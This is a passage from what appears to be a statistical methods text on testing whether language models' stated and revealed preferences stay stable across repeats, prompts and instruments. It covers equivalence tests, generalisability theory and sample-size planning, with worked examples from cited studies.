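The harder problem is that, without a rule, the author decides how to interpret the estimate after seeing it. One author could describe a four-point fall as "essentially unchanged" and another could call the same fall "a possible decline of 13 points". A loss calculation doesn't prevent this if the author also chooses the losses afterwards. With a probability of 0.90, setting $k$ at 8 favours treating the preference as stable, while setting it at 10 favours not doing so.

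Confidence intervals also require a choice of level, and *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) points out that researchers who abandon significance tests will probably still compute them. The example is undetermined at the 5 per cent level but would just pass an equivalence test at 10 per cent, so an author who could pick the level after seeing the data could claim stability. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) accepts that no single threshold suits every study, but says each study should set an appropriate one in advance.

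These arguments support keeping a verdict where a decision depends on it, but they don't justify publishing the verdict alone. If a paper also reports the estimate, its interval and the number of calls, readers who would choose a different margin or weigh errors differently can reach their own conclusions.

### Sampling until the estimate is precise

Extra calls to a model are cheap compared with extra human participants, so a researcher can keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough, for instance until the 95 per cent interval for the change extends no more than five percentage points either side of the estimate. With rates near 0.70 and 0.66, that takes about 670 calls per occasion. NannyML's software documentation, *hdi+rope with minimum precision*, recommends waiting until the interval narrows to a set width before applying the region rule, so that a random run of extreme results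 does not decide the outcome.

Stopping once the interval reaches a set width has little effect on an equivalence test's error rate, because the width depends only weakly on the size of the observed change. Stopping as soon as the test returns "stable" makes a false stable verdict more likely. Suppose the true fall is exactly ten points and the researcher runs the test after every 200 calls per occasion, up to 2,000. The chance that at least one of the ten tests returns a false stable verdict is roughly 17 per cent, not 5, and it approaches certainty if there is no limit on the number of tests. Running each of the ten tests at the 0.5 per cent level keeps the overall risk at or below 5 per cent but requires more calls.

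For a given prior, the posterior depends only on the data and not on how the researcher decided when to stop, so Bayesians often say that stopping rules do not matter to them. If true rates were distributed as the prior assumes, at least 95 per cent of the studies that stopped at a posterior probability of 0.95 would be right. But this is an average over the prior, and the error rate at a particular true rate can be higher. With flat priors, stopping at 0.95 is nearly the same rule as stopping when the equivalence test passes, so for a true fall of exactly ten points it has the same error rate of roughly 17 per cent.

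Bayes factors have a similar limitation. In the example, the Bayes factor was 6 in favor of no change at 200 calls, so a researcher whose rule was to stop once it reached 5 could have stopped there. If the observed rates had stayed the same up to 4,000 calls, the factor would have been 41 in favor of a change.

The choice of when to stop collecting data can also distort estimates reported without a verdict. If a researcher stops when the observed change happens to look small, the published estimate will tend to be too small, and the usual interval will no longer have its stated coverage.

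A researcher who wants to compare two occasions has to reach the required precision on the first, before knowing whether anything will change, because they cannot add calls to it once the provider has replaced the model. If the first occasion had only 200 calls and a rate of 0.70, the 95 per cent interval for the change will extend more than six percentage points each way, however many calls the researcher makes later.

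## Does a stable preference have to survive a change of prompt?

More calls make an estimate more precise, but only for the prompt used. In the running example, a model chooses between sorting forty words and skipping the task. The researcher could pose the same choice in many other ways, for example by replacing "skip" with "decline" or by asking the model to rate each option out of ten. Suppose the model sorts the words in 55 per cent of calls with the original prompt and 20 per cent with a reworded one. Some researchers would call the preference unstable, while others would say that the rewording changed the question.

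The table lists the main kinds of repeat, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Repeat | What changes | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Identical request | only the random draw | sampling noise |
| Later session | the date, and perhaps the model or its software | change over time |
| Reversed option order | which option comes first | a bias towards one position |
| Rewording | the words but not the meaning | sensitivity to phrasing |
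| Different instrument | the question format and the scoring | a preference specific to one format |

In psychology, test-retest reliability is agreement between sessions, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between equivalent versions of a test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies both terms to language models, treating alternative wordings, option labels and response formats as parallel forms. Neither kind of reliability can substitute for the other, because a preference can stay the same across every rewording today and still change by next month.

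### When every output is identical

Repeating a test with the same prompts can produce a perfect result that reveals almost nothing about the model. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested how well eight models' expressed confidence matches their accuracy. Some of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 3 27B, returned byte-identical outputs in 40 repeats, so the test-retest correlation was 1.00. A separate check of 120 repeats, on services whose outputs varied, gave a rho of 0.929. Oliveira calls this code stability and lists the lack of parallel forms among the study's limitations.

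If a service always returns the same output to the same request, 40 calls provide no more information than one. With greedy decoding, a model that gives option A a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.95 would both pick A 40 times out of 40. Neither result would show whether the model would make the same choice if the options were swapped. Lin adds that temperature 0, where test-retest reliability is highest, may also be the setting least like ordinary use.

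Sampling at a higher temperature reveals the choice rate, but only for one wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about models that score texts. One of its simulated judges always gives the same score under a given wording, but its scores have a variance of 0.175 between wordings. A researcher who resampled this judge with any single wording would find no variation.

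### The case for testing only one prompt

A company that lets a model accept or skip tasks may always use the same prompt. To predict how often the model will skip a task, the company needs to run that prompt repeatedly, including in later sessions. It does not need the model's answers to a questionnaire. The claim "with this prompt, the model accepts the task in 55 per cent of calls" is precise, and results from other prompts cannot refute it.

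A change of prompt may also change what the researcher is measuring. Wang and colleagues distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones, which they measure by having models carry out the tasks they choose. They note that the two differ systematically in people. If a model rates a task highly but avoids doing it, both measurements may be reliable, and a rule that treats one as a failed repeat of the other would hide an interesting difference.

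People do not meet the broad standard either. How much people say they would pay for something depends on how the question is framed, so Ford and colleagues argue that the relevant comparison is whether models are less consistent than the people whose judgments they stand in for. Framing effects are not usually taken to mean that people have no preferences.

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the variation between templates came from scoring methods such as rigid answer matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Rigid scoring can similarly misread or discard a model's choices in a preference test.

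### The case for varying the prompt

The claim "The model prefers sorting to skipping" does not mention a prompt, so readers will expect it to hold for prompts the researcher never tried. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg that tested moral preferences reported in earlier work on GPT models. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of them. The labels are irrelevant to the moral question, so it is hard to call a choice that depends on them a moral preference. Welfare researchers want to know what a model prefers across conversations that users will phrase in many ways, and a preference that appears under only one wording is weak evidence of what the model prefers under others.

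Supporters of the broad view therefore want researchers to vary anything that should not affect the model's preference. The evidence is mixed on how much such changes matter.

Option order often has a detectable effect. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 35 model configurations in *STONIC* and found a significant position effect in all 18 that gave enough valid answers. The effects ranged from 11 percentage points against the first option to 16 points in its favour. The median was two points in its favour, which understates the typical size because the effects ran in both directions.

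Some questionnaire designs give less stable results. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models personality questionnaires at temperature 0, with the questions in 250 random orders. The standard deviation of answers to the same question exceeded 0.3 on a five-point scale even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, which they regard as substantial instability. But a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the variation in the largest models may be fairly modest.

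The order of the questions mattered in that study because the models could see their earlier questions and answers. Starting a fresh conversation for every call avoids this source of variation, but not the effect of wording. When Tosato and colleagues used 100 paraphrases of each question, the four largest models' answers varied significantly more than they had under reordering, while the 19 smaller models showed no significant difference. Explicit reasoning generally made the answers more variable.

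Studies of choices have found smaller effects of wording. In the film study, rankings from three wordings of the question agreed closely. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what to protect, for example a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour, both in the rain. Another model rewrote 285 prompts, and the researchers gave the 262 rewrites that passed their checks to four models, four times each. They found no statistically reliable shift in how often the models chose the subject (here, the dog). The study gives a confidence interval for each shift, so readers can compare it with their own margin. Opposite changes on different prompts could still cancel out.

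Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open-weight models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable outcomes settled quickly under repeated sampling, but the models disagreed widely with each other. They conclude that the choice of model affects the results more than the wording of the prompt does. This suggests that a preference can survive rewording, but switching to an entirely different instrument is a larger change.

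### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much each kind of change contributes to the variation in a measurement. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). It treats each measurement as one draw from a "universe" of measurements, which *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* defines as everything a decision maker would accept in place of the observation they have.

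A facet is anything that can vary between these measurements, such as the prompt or the date. A facet is fixed if the researcher's claim covers only the conditions in the study, and random if those conditions stand for a larger set. For example, *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* treats its raters as a random sample from an infinite supply of interchangeable raters. The narrow view of preference stability treats the prompt as fixed, and the broad view treats it as random.

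Suppose several models each receive scores for the same set of outcomes, through $n_i$ instruments with $n_r$ repeats per instrument. The pattern of a model's scores across outcomes is its profile. The generalisability coefficient estimates how well the differences between models' profiles would recur with new instruments and new repeats:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mio}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_r}}$$

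Here $\sigma^2_{mo}$ is the variance from differences between models that are consistent across instruments, $\sigma^2_{mio}$ is the variance from differences between models that depend on the instrument, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance between repeats. The formula resembles an intraclass correlation for an average, but it has two sources of error. Adding instruments reduces both error terms, while adding repeats reduces only the $\sigma^2_e$ term.

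A second version of the coefficient also counts shifts in level as error, like the agreement form of the intraclass correlation. The two versions can give similar values. For a questionnaire on phone addiction, *A Generalizability Analysis of the Mobile Phone Addiction Tendency Scale* reports 0.876 for the first and 0.855 for the second.

Researchers can also compute separate reliability coefficients for different sources of error. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on physiological measurements in psychology, distinguishes a coefficient of equivalence across parallel forms, a coefficient of stability over time, and a coefficient that counts both sources of error. Researchers who report only the "reliability" of a preference should therefore specify which coefficient they mean.

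### Fifteen outcomes through five instruments

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) applied this theory to model welfare research. Published studies disagree about whether models have coherent preferences, but they use different models, outcomes and instruments, so readers cannot tell which difference explains the disagreement. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and varied the instrument.

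The study covered 15 outcomes, including shutdown, memory loss between conversations and the freedom to leave a distressing interaction. Hung put them to eight models through five instruments, five times each, for a total of 11,400 scored calls at temperature 1. The instruments were:

- a forced choice between two described states
- a prediction by the model of its own forthcoming choice
- a ramp with numerical levels, in which the model collects points at a stated cost and the score is the level at which it stops
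- a similar ramp with levels described in words
- a direct question about the rate at which one outcome trades against another.

These scores have different units, so Hung standardised them for each combination of model and instrument. The balanced analysis includes five of the eight models and gives the following variances.

| Source of variance | Variance |
|---|---|
| Order of outcomes shared by all models and instruments | 0.1883 |
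| Order shared by the models but specific to an instrument | 0.3124 |
| Differences between models that recur across instruments | 0.0279 |
| Differences between models that depend on the instrument | 0.1963 |
| Variation between repeats | 0.3279 |

87.6 per cent of the variance that distinguishes one model from another depends on the instrument (0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279)). To check whether the method would produce a high share anyway, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the instruments had no effect. The share still averaged 27.8 per cent because of sampling noise and the unequal precision of the scores. Its 95th percentile was 36.5 per cent and its maximum was 44.2 per cent, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the observed share.

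With five instruments and five repeats, the generalisability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{25}} = 0.348$$

The coefficient is 0.051 with one instrument and one repeat. Repeating the same instrument helps little, because even unlimited repeats would raise the coefficient only to 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963), or 0.12. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each.

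The estimate of 38 instruments is highly uncertain. The usual 95 per cent interval for the coefficient of 0.348, calculated from the published variances, runs from about 0.04 to 0.58, which corresponds to between about 15 and several hundred instruments. The result is much better evidence that one instrument is too few than that 38 would be enough.

The average also hides differences between outcomes. Hung calculated a coefficient for each outcome, and only human oversight exceeded 0.80, at 0.894. With only five models, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.99, so it would fail a rule that required the lower limit to reach 0.80. The coefficient was zero for weight deletion, compute reduction, memory continuity and leaving a distressing interaction. Hung points out that these zeros mean the instruments found no reproducible differences between models, not that models are indifferent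 to those outcomes.

### Instruments that agree and instruments that do not

Similar instruments gave closely matching results. Averaged over all eight models, the profiles from the forced choice and the self-prediction had a correlation of 0.99, and those from the two ramps had a correlation of 0.86. But the forced choice had a correlation of 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal ramp.

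Hung had predicted that no correlation would be negative, and acknowledges that an error in the direction of the verbal ramp could explain the two that were. But a simple reversal is not a very convincing explanation, because correcting it would also change the correlation between the two ramps from 0.86 to −0.86, although they use almost the same format. The correction would also leave the correlation between the forced choice and the numerical ramp near zero.

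Results might also differ between formats because the model has several preference orderings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes. The model might follow one ordering when it chooses between outcomes and another when it puts a price on them. Hung's analysis shows how much the profile depends on the instrument but not why, so it cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

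### Refusals and missing answers

The balanced analysis requires a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repeat. Of the 3,000 combinations, 158 had no usable score, and these came from Hermes 3.1 (114), Claude Opus 4.8 (39) and Llama 3.1 (five). Hung excluded all three models, so the figure of 87.6 per cent describes only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

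The gaps were not random. Claude refused 18.4 per cent of its scored calls, and Hermes often ran past the length limit. Refusals also depended on the instrument. The exchange-rate question produced 71.9 per cent valid answers, compared with 92.3 per cent for the verbal ramp. A model that answers one instrument and refuses another is inconsistent in a way the variances do not capture. The loss of Claude also matters because its developer publishes welfare assessments.

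Claude answered zero to every scored question about exchange rates, and Gemini answered zero to 96 per cent of them. Gemini stayed in the analysis, and standardising stretched its few non-zero answers to the same spread as a normal profile. This could have exaggerated the disagreement between instruments, but it cannot explain most of it. When Hung left out each instrument in turn, the share that depends on the instrument stayed between 0.813 and 0.934. Leaving out four outcomes that fitted the verbal scale poorly lowered it to 0.777.

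Standardising also removed differences in level, so the analysis cannot detect an instrument that makes every outcome more acceptable by the same amount. Hung made all the calls within 102 minutes, so the repeats provide no evidence about later sessions. The hypotheses and analysis rules were in the study's own repository before the calls began, but Hung did not register them with a third party.

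### One model's profile, or the differences between models?

As with the intraclass correlation, telling models apart and recovering one model's profile are separate questions. Hung's coefficient of 0.348 answers only the first, so it treats any order of outcomes that all five models share as no signal. A researcher who wants to know whether a single model's profile survives a change of instrument should count the shared order as part of the signal. The instrument-specific order that all models share then has to count as error:

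$$\frac{0.1883 + 0.0279}{0.1883 + 0.0279 + \dfrac{0.3124 + 0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{25}} \approx 0.65$$

This result is calculated from Hung's published table, and Hung does not report it. By the same calculation, a coefficient of 0.80 would require about 11 instruments instead of 38. The next table extends the comparison to the narrow view, with five repeats per instrument throughout. Hung reports the two figures for differences between models under new instruments, and the other four are calculated from the same variances.

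| What has to recur | Same instrument again | One instrument, generalising to others | Five instruments, generalising to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between models' profiles | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| One model's own profile | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the same data would therefore show that a model's own profile is stable if the researcher's claim covers only one instrument, but the profile would fall well short if the claim covers others.

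Even 0.65 probably overstates how well a profile survives a real change of format. The estimate of what the instruments share is an average over all ten pairs, and the two pairs of near-duplicates raise it. The five instruments also attached no consequences to the model's choices. Hung planned a behavioural task with real penalties and rewards but did not build it.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

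Chetvergov and colleagues compared formats on a much larger set of questions, using 5,144 situations from four collections that ranged from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over AI policy. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote a free-form answer. All calls used temperature 0.

One of their examples shows how much a model's answers can differ between formats. GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When it answered freely, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

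Across the full set, ratings predicted choices to some extent. In the 17 configurations with usable data, models chose the response they had rated higher at a median rate of about 73 per cent, with tied ratings counting as half. The relationship was positive in every collection for all 17, but only ten met the study's stricter criteria. These required valid answers for at least 80 per cent of the items in every collection, a significant result after correction for multiple tests, and the same direction in at least three collections. The direction also had to stay the same when the researchers left out any one collection.

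The researchers then used automatic scoring tools to describe each model's responses in terms of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The median rank correlation between the resulting profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. The researchers treat none of these correlations as confirmed, because no configuration had enough scorable text in all four collections. The main scoring tool detected no value in almost half of the free answers, so some of the lower agreement with free answers may come from the tool rather than the models.

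A more direct measure of behaviour gave a stronger result. When models had to choose between their own earlier free answer and a ready-made response, all 17 configurations that met the criteria for this test preferred their own. The median effect was 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. This pattern was consistent across the two formats, even though the values inferred from them often differed.

Chetvergov and colleagues keep the narrower claim when the evidence does not support a broader one. If a model's ratings predict its choices but the comparison with free text is inconclusive, they report only the first result. Lin similarly requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. This is better than requiring every study to pass every kind of repeat, provided that researchers state which prompts or formats their conclusion covers.

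The company with one fixed prompt needs only repeated calls and later sessions. A researcher who wants to say that the model itself prefers sorting to skipping needs rewordings, both option orders and at least one instrument from a different family. Adding self-prediction to a forced choice would be a weak test, because in Hung's data those two instruments agree almost perfectly with each other and hardly at all with the ramps.

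## How many sampled outputs a verdict needs

After identifying which kinds of repeat a claim requires, a researcher has to decide how many calls to make. With too few, the verdict will usually be "undetermined" even if the preference has not changed. Before collecting data, the researcher can use power analysis to calculate how many calls are needed for a stated probability, conventionally 0.80, of returning "stable" when the preference is stable.

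Textbook sample-size formulas assume independent observations, but calls to a model are grouped by task. 200 calls on one task give different information from one call on each of 200 tasks. The grouping does not matter when there is only one task.

### A single task

Suppose a model accepts a task at a true rate $p$ on both occasions, and the researcher runs an equivalence test with margin $m$. The number of calls needed on each occasion is

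$$k = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2})^2}{m^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the error rate of each one-sided test, $\beta$ is one minus the power, and $z_x$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $x$. The observed change must lie at least $z_\alpha$ standard errors inside the margin to pass. The formula halves $\beta$ because chance can push the observed change too close to either end of the range.

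With $p = 0.70$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a power of 0.80, the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 1.282, and a ten-point margin requires about 360 calls per occasion. A five-point margin requires about 1,440, because halving the margin quadruples the number of calls. If the rate $p$ is 0.50, a ten-point margin requires about 430 calls, but at 0.95 it requires only about 80, so a researcher who has no estimate of the rate should plan for 0.50.

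This calculation assumes that the rate has not moved at all. If it has really changed by $\delta$, the test has to distinguish $\delta$ from the margin, and the relevant distance is $m - |\delta|$. Unless $\delta$ is close to zero, only the nearer end of the range poses a risk, so $\beta$ is no longer halved:

$$k = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{(m-|\delta|)^2}$$

If the true change is four points and the margin is ten, a study needs about 720 calls per occasion, twice as many as if there were no change. It needs about 1,600 for a change of six points and 6,500 for eight. Researchers who expect small, harmless changes should set their sample size accordingly, because 360 calls per occasion would give only about a 54 per cent chance of declaring a four-point change negligible.

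Singh uses a similar formula to plan comparisons of compressed models. It assumes a true difference of zero but does not halve $\beta$, so the power under that assumption is about 60 per cent, not the stated 80. In the example above, the same omission would give 260 calls instead of 360.

If ten tasks are tested separately and each has a rate of 0.70 that doesn't change between occasions, each task needs about 650 calls per occasion for all ten to pass 80 per cent of the time.

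### More tasks or more calls?

Suppose instead that the researcher tests the average change over $n$ tasks, with $k$ calls per task on each occasion. The variance of the estimated average change is

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}{nk}$$

The item variance $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ measures how much the true change varies across tasks. The call variance $\sigma^2_{\text{call}}$ is the sampling variance of the difference between one call on the first occasion and one on the second. More calls reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. The same reasoning explains why adding instruments helped more than adding repeats in Hung's data.

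Suppose the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives an item variance of 0.0225, and the call variance is 0.42, as for a rate of 0.70. The researcher can make 6,000 calls per occasion. Thirty tasks with 200 calls each give a standard error of 0.029, and 300 tasks with 20 calls each give 0.012. With 30 tasks, even unlimited calls would reduce the standard error only to 0.027. If the true average change is zero and the margin is five points, the verdict is "stable" in fewer than one in ten studies with the first design and in almost all studies with the second.

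The next table gives the number of tasks needed for a power of 0.80 with that five-point margin.

| Calls per task on each occasion | Tasks needed | Total calls on each occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,516 | 1,516 |
| 5 | 365 | 1,825 |
| 20 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 106 | 5,300 |
| 200 | 85 | 17,000 |

Making one call per task requires the fewest calls, but the researcher has to write 1,516 tasks and learns almost nothing about each one. Stanford AIMS Lab adds that, with a single trial, no analysis can separate an effect specific to one item from random noise. This matters for stability because opposite changes in different tasks can cancel out in the average.

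If tasks are expensive to write, the best compromise depends on costs. Let $c$ be the cost of preparing one task, divided by the cost of making one call on it on each occasion. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when

$$k = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}}$$

With the variances above, the best number of calls per task is about 14 if $c$ is 10 and about 43 if $c$ is 100.

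All these figures assume that the researcher uses the same tasks on both occasions. Using new tasks the second time would add noise, because some tasks are more popular than others. If the rates had a variance of 0.04 across tasks, the standard error for 30 tasks with 200 calls each would rise from 0.029 to 0.052. Singh reports that pairing similarly reduces the number of questions needed in benchmarks. Certifying a compressed model within two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, takes 2,164 questions when both models answer the same ones, whereas the formula for independent samples would require 7,727.

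### Why pooled calls look too precise

Pooling the 6,000 calls and treating them as independent would give a standard error below 0.009 for either design. For the design with 30 tasks, the correct figure is more than three times as large, because 200 calls on one task are not 200 separate pieces of evidence about how the model's preferences have changed in general. If the model's preference has weakened only for that task, all 200 calls will reflect it.

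Miller (2024) gave an early statement of this point for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers, and shows that repeated answers reduce only the second. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

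When every task has the same number of calls, a simple remedy is to calculate one change per task and divide the standard deviation of those changes by the square root of the number of tasks. The resulting standard error includes both sources of variance. For more complicated designs, a clustered standard error allows for correlation within groups, as does a block bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks with all their calls.

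The cost of grouping is often expressed as a design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation between observations on the same item, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.0225/0.4425, or about 0.05. Even with a correlation this small, 200 calls per task give a design effect of 11, so the 6,000 calls are equivalent to only about 540 independent ones. With 20 calls per task, the same 6,000 calls would be equivalent to about 3,050.

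Real studies lose as much information to correlation. *AMEL* (2026), which examines how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, had 8,387 observations on 63 items. The correlation within items was only 0.066, but it reduced the effective number of observations to about 870. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each programming task 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. With a design effect of 12.4, 13 repeats gave barely more information than one. The study's original power calculation counted pairs of runs instead of tasks, and so overestimated the information the design could provide.

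Tasks can form groups as well. Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times as large as naive ones on a reading test with many questions per passage. The increase came from related questions, although *evalci* (2026), a software package that computes such errors, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item. A researcher who turns 30 tasks into 300 by changing a few words in each may therefore gain very little precision. If the results for all ten versions of a task vary together, the standard error goes back up from 0.012 to 0.029.

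*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about cheap calls. It proves that statistical power rises with the number of responses and gives an example in which going from 100 to 1,000 responses raises power from 0.516 to above 0.999. The proof assumes that responses are independent. If the 1,000 responses were ten answers to each of 100 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, they would be equivalent to about 182 independent responses, and power would be about 0.77.

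Pooling is defensible if the claim covers only the tasks in the study. The item variance then drops out of the standard error, which is about 0.008 under either design. The researcher has to state this limit in the conclusion, as in "the average rate on these 30 tasks has changed by less than five points".

### Repeats at temperature 0

When every output for an item is identical, as for some of the models Oliveira tested, the correlation within the item is 1 and the design effect equals the number of calls per item. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran each of 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature 0, and the answers barely varied. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. The study therefore analyses one proportion per scenario and reports agreement between runs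 separately.

Lowering the temperature is also a poor way to reduce noise. In Miller's example, where the questions' answer probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 at temperature 1 and the randomness of a single answer adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0 the randomness disappears, but every probability becomes 0 or 1, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and repeated calls can no longer reduce it.

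Miller recommends using the probabilities of the answer tokens instead, as *Social Priors* does. This removes the call variance for a model that answers without reasoning first. With the item variance used above, a five-point margin would then require 78 tasks. Each task would need one call per option order, because using probabilities does not remove a bias towards the first option.

### Why an unchanged preference can fail a threshold

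Sampling noise makes an estimated change less precise, but it does not systematically push the estimate up or down. Reliability coefficients behave differently, because noise lowers their expected value. Suppose the true rates have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04 across tasks, and nothing changes between two occasions. The average sampling variance of a single call is $0.5 - 0.5^2 - 0.04$, or 0.21, so the expected correlation between the two sets of observed rates is approximately

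$$r = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.21/k}$$

Reliability is 0.16 with one call per task. The Spearman–Brown formula converts that value to 0.49 for 5 calls, 0.79 for 20, and 0.90 for 50.

A rule with a threshold of 0.80 would therefore reject many unchanged preferences. With 30 tasks and 20 calls per task, the observed correlation would exceed 0.80 only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent with 50 calls per task. At 20 calls, adding tasks makes the rule reject unchanged preferences more often, because the observed correlation settles closer to 0.79, which is below the threshold. The researcher needs more calls per task here, whereas adding tasks was usually better for the average change.

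If the scores are roughly normal, a Pearson correlation of 0.79 corresponds to a Spearman's rho of about 0.78 but a Kendall's tau of only about 0.58. Even if the preference has not changed, it would take about 100 calls per task to reach an expected tau of 0.80.

Researchers can correct for this by estimating the reliability within each occasion. They split the calls on each task into two halves, correlate the halves, and apply the Spearman–Brown formula to get the reliability of the full set. With 20 calls per task, the halves would have an expected correlation of 0.66, which the formula raises to 0.79. If the correlation between occasions is 0.60, dividing by 0.79 gives a corrected value of 0.76, so noise explains only part of the shortfall from 1. The correction also widens the confidence interval and can produce values above 1, so correcting cannot replace an adequate number of calls.

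### Sample sizes for the intraclass correlation

To show that an intraclass correlation (ICC) exceeds a threshold, the researcher needs enough items for the lower confidence limit to clear it. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, compare the available methods for the one-way form. A formula that Walter, Eliasziw and Donner published in 1998 gives the number of items $n$ for $t$ occasions:

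$$n = 1 + \frac{2t\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{(t-1)\left[\ln\dfrac{F(\rho_A)}{F(\rho_0)}\right]^2} \qquad\qquad F(\rho) = \frac{1+(t-1)\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With two occasions, a threshold $\rho_0$ of 0.80 and an expected ICC $\rho_A$ of 0.90, a researcher needs 46 items to reach a power of 0.80. If the expected ICC is 0.85, the researcher needs about 250 items.

The expected ICC depends on the number of calls, so the next table shows the two calculations together for an unchanged preference with the same spread of rates as before.

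| Calls per task on each occasion | Expected ICC | Tasks needed to show that it exceeds 0.80 | Total calls on each occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 | no number is enough | – |
| 25 | 0.83 | about 1,010 | about 25,000 |
| 30 | 0.85 | about 240 | about 7,200 |
| 50 | 0.905 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 13 | 1,300 |

The formula assumes normally distributed scores with equal error variances. Choice rates meet these assumptions only approximately, so the table is a rough guide, especially the last row.

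Bonett (2002) starts instead from the width $w$ that the researcher wants for the 95 per cent confidence interval:

$$n = 1 + \frac{8\,z_{0.025}^2\,(1-\rho)^2\,[1+(t-1)\rho]^2}{t(t-1)\,w^2}$$

For an ICC of 0.80 and two occasions, 51 items give an interval 0.2 wide on average, but many studies of that size will produce wider intervals. Using a more accurate type of interval, Mondal and colleagues calculate that it takes 81 items to be 90 per cent sure of a width no greater than 0.2. They also advise against planning a threshold test with the simple interval behind Bonett's formula. In one of their scenarios, it gave a power of 0.729 when the target was 0.80.

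The agreement form, which counts a common shift against stability, is much harder to plan for. In *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*, Mondal, Cassese and colleagues (2025) studied subjects scored by several raters, which correspond to tasks repeated on several occasions here. With only two or three raters, 1,000 subjects were not enough for a power of 0.80 when the variance between raters was at least half the error variance. With ten raters, 11 or 12 subjects were enough when the variance between raters was half the error variance, the threshold was 0.70 and the true coefficient was 0.90.

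More tasks can't solve this problem, because two occasions give only one comparison for estimating how much scores shift between occasions in general. In the earlier example of the halved rates, the estimated variance of the shift was about five times the error variance, well inside the range where two occasions are too few. Few researchers can measure a model on ten occasions before it is replaced. Researchers who care only about two particular dates don't need to estimate the variance of shifts. They can test the average change against a margin and use the consistency form to check whether the gaps between tasks reappear on the second date.

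### Sample sizes for rank correlations

Bonett and Wright (2000) give a first approximation for correlations, again based on the width of the 95 per cent interval:

$$n = 4c^2(1-r^2)^2\left(\frac{z_{0.025}}{w}\right)^2 + b$$

For Pearson's correlation, $c^2$ is 1 and $b$ is 3. For Spearman's rho, $c^2$ is $1 + r^2/2$ and $b$ is 3. For Kendall's tau, $c^2$ is 0.437 and $b$ is 4. With an expected value of 0.80 and a width of 0.2, Pearson's correlation requires about 53 items and Spearman's rho about 69.

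The same constants serve for a threshold. On Fisher's transformed scale, the squared standard error of each coefficient is $c^2/(n-b)$, which gives

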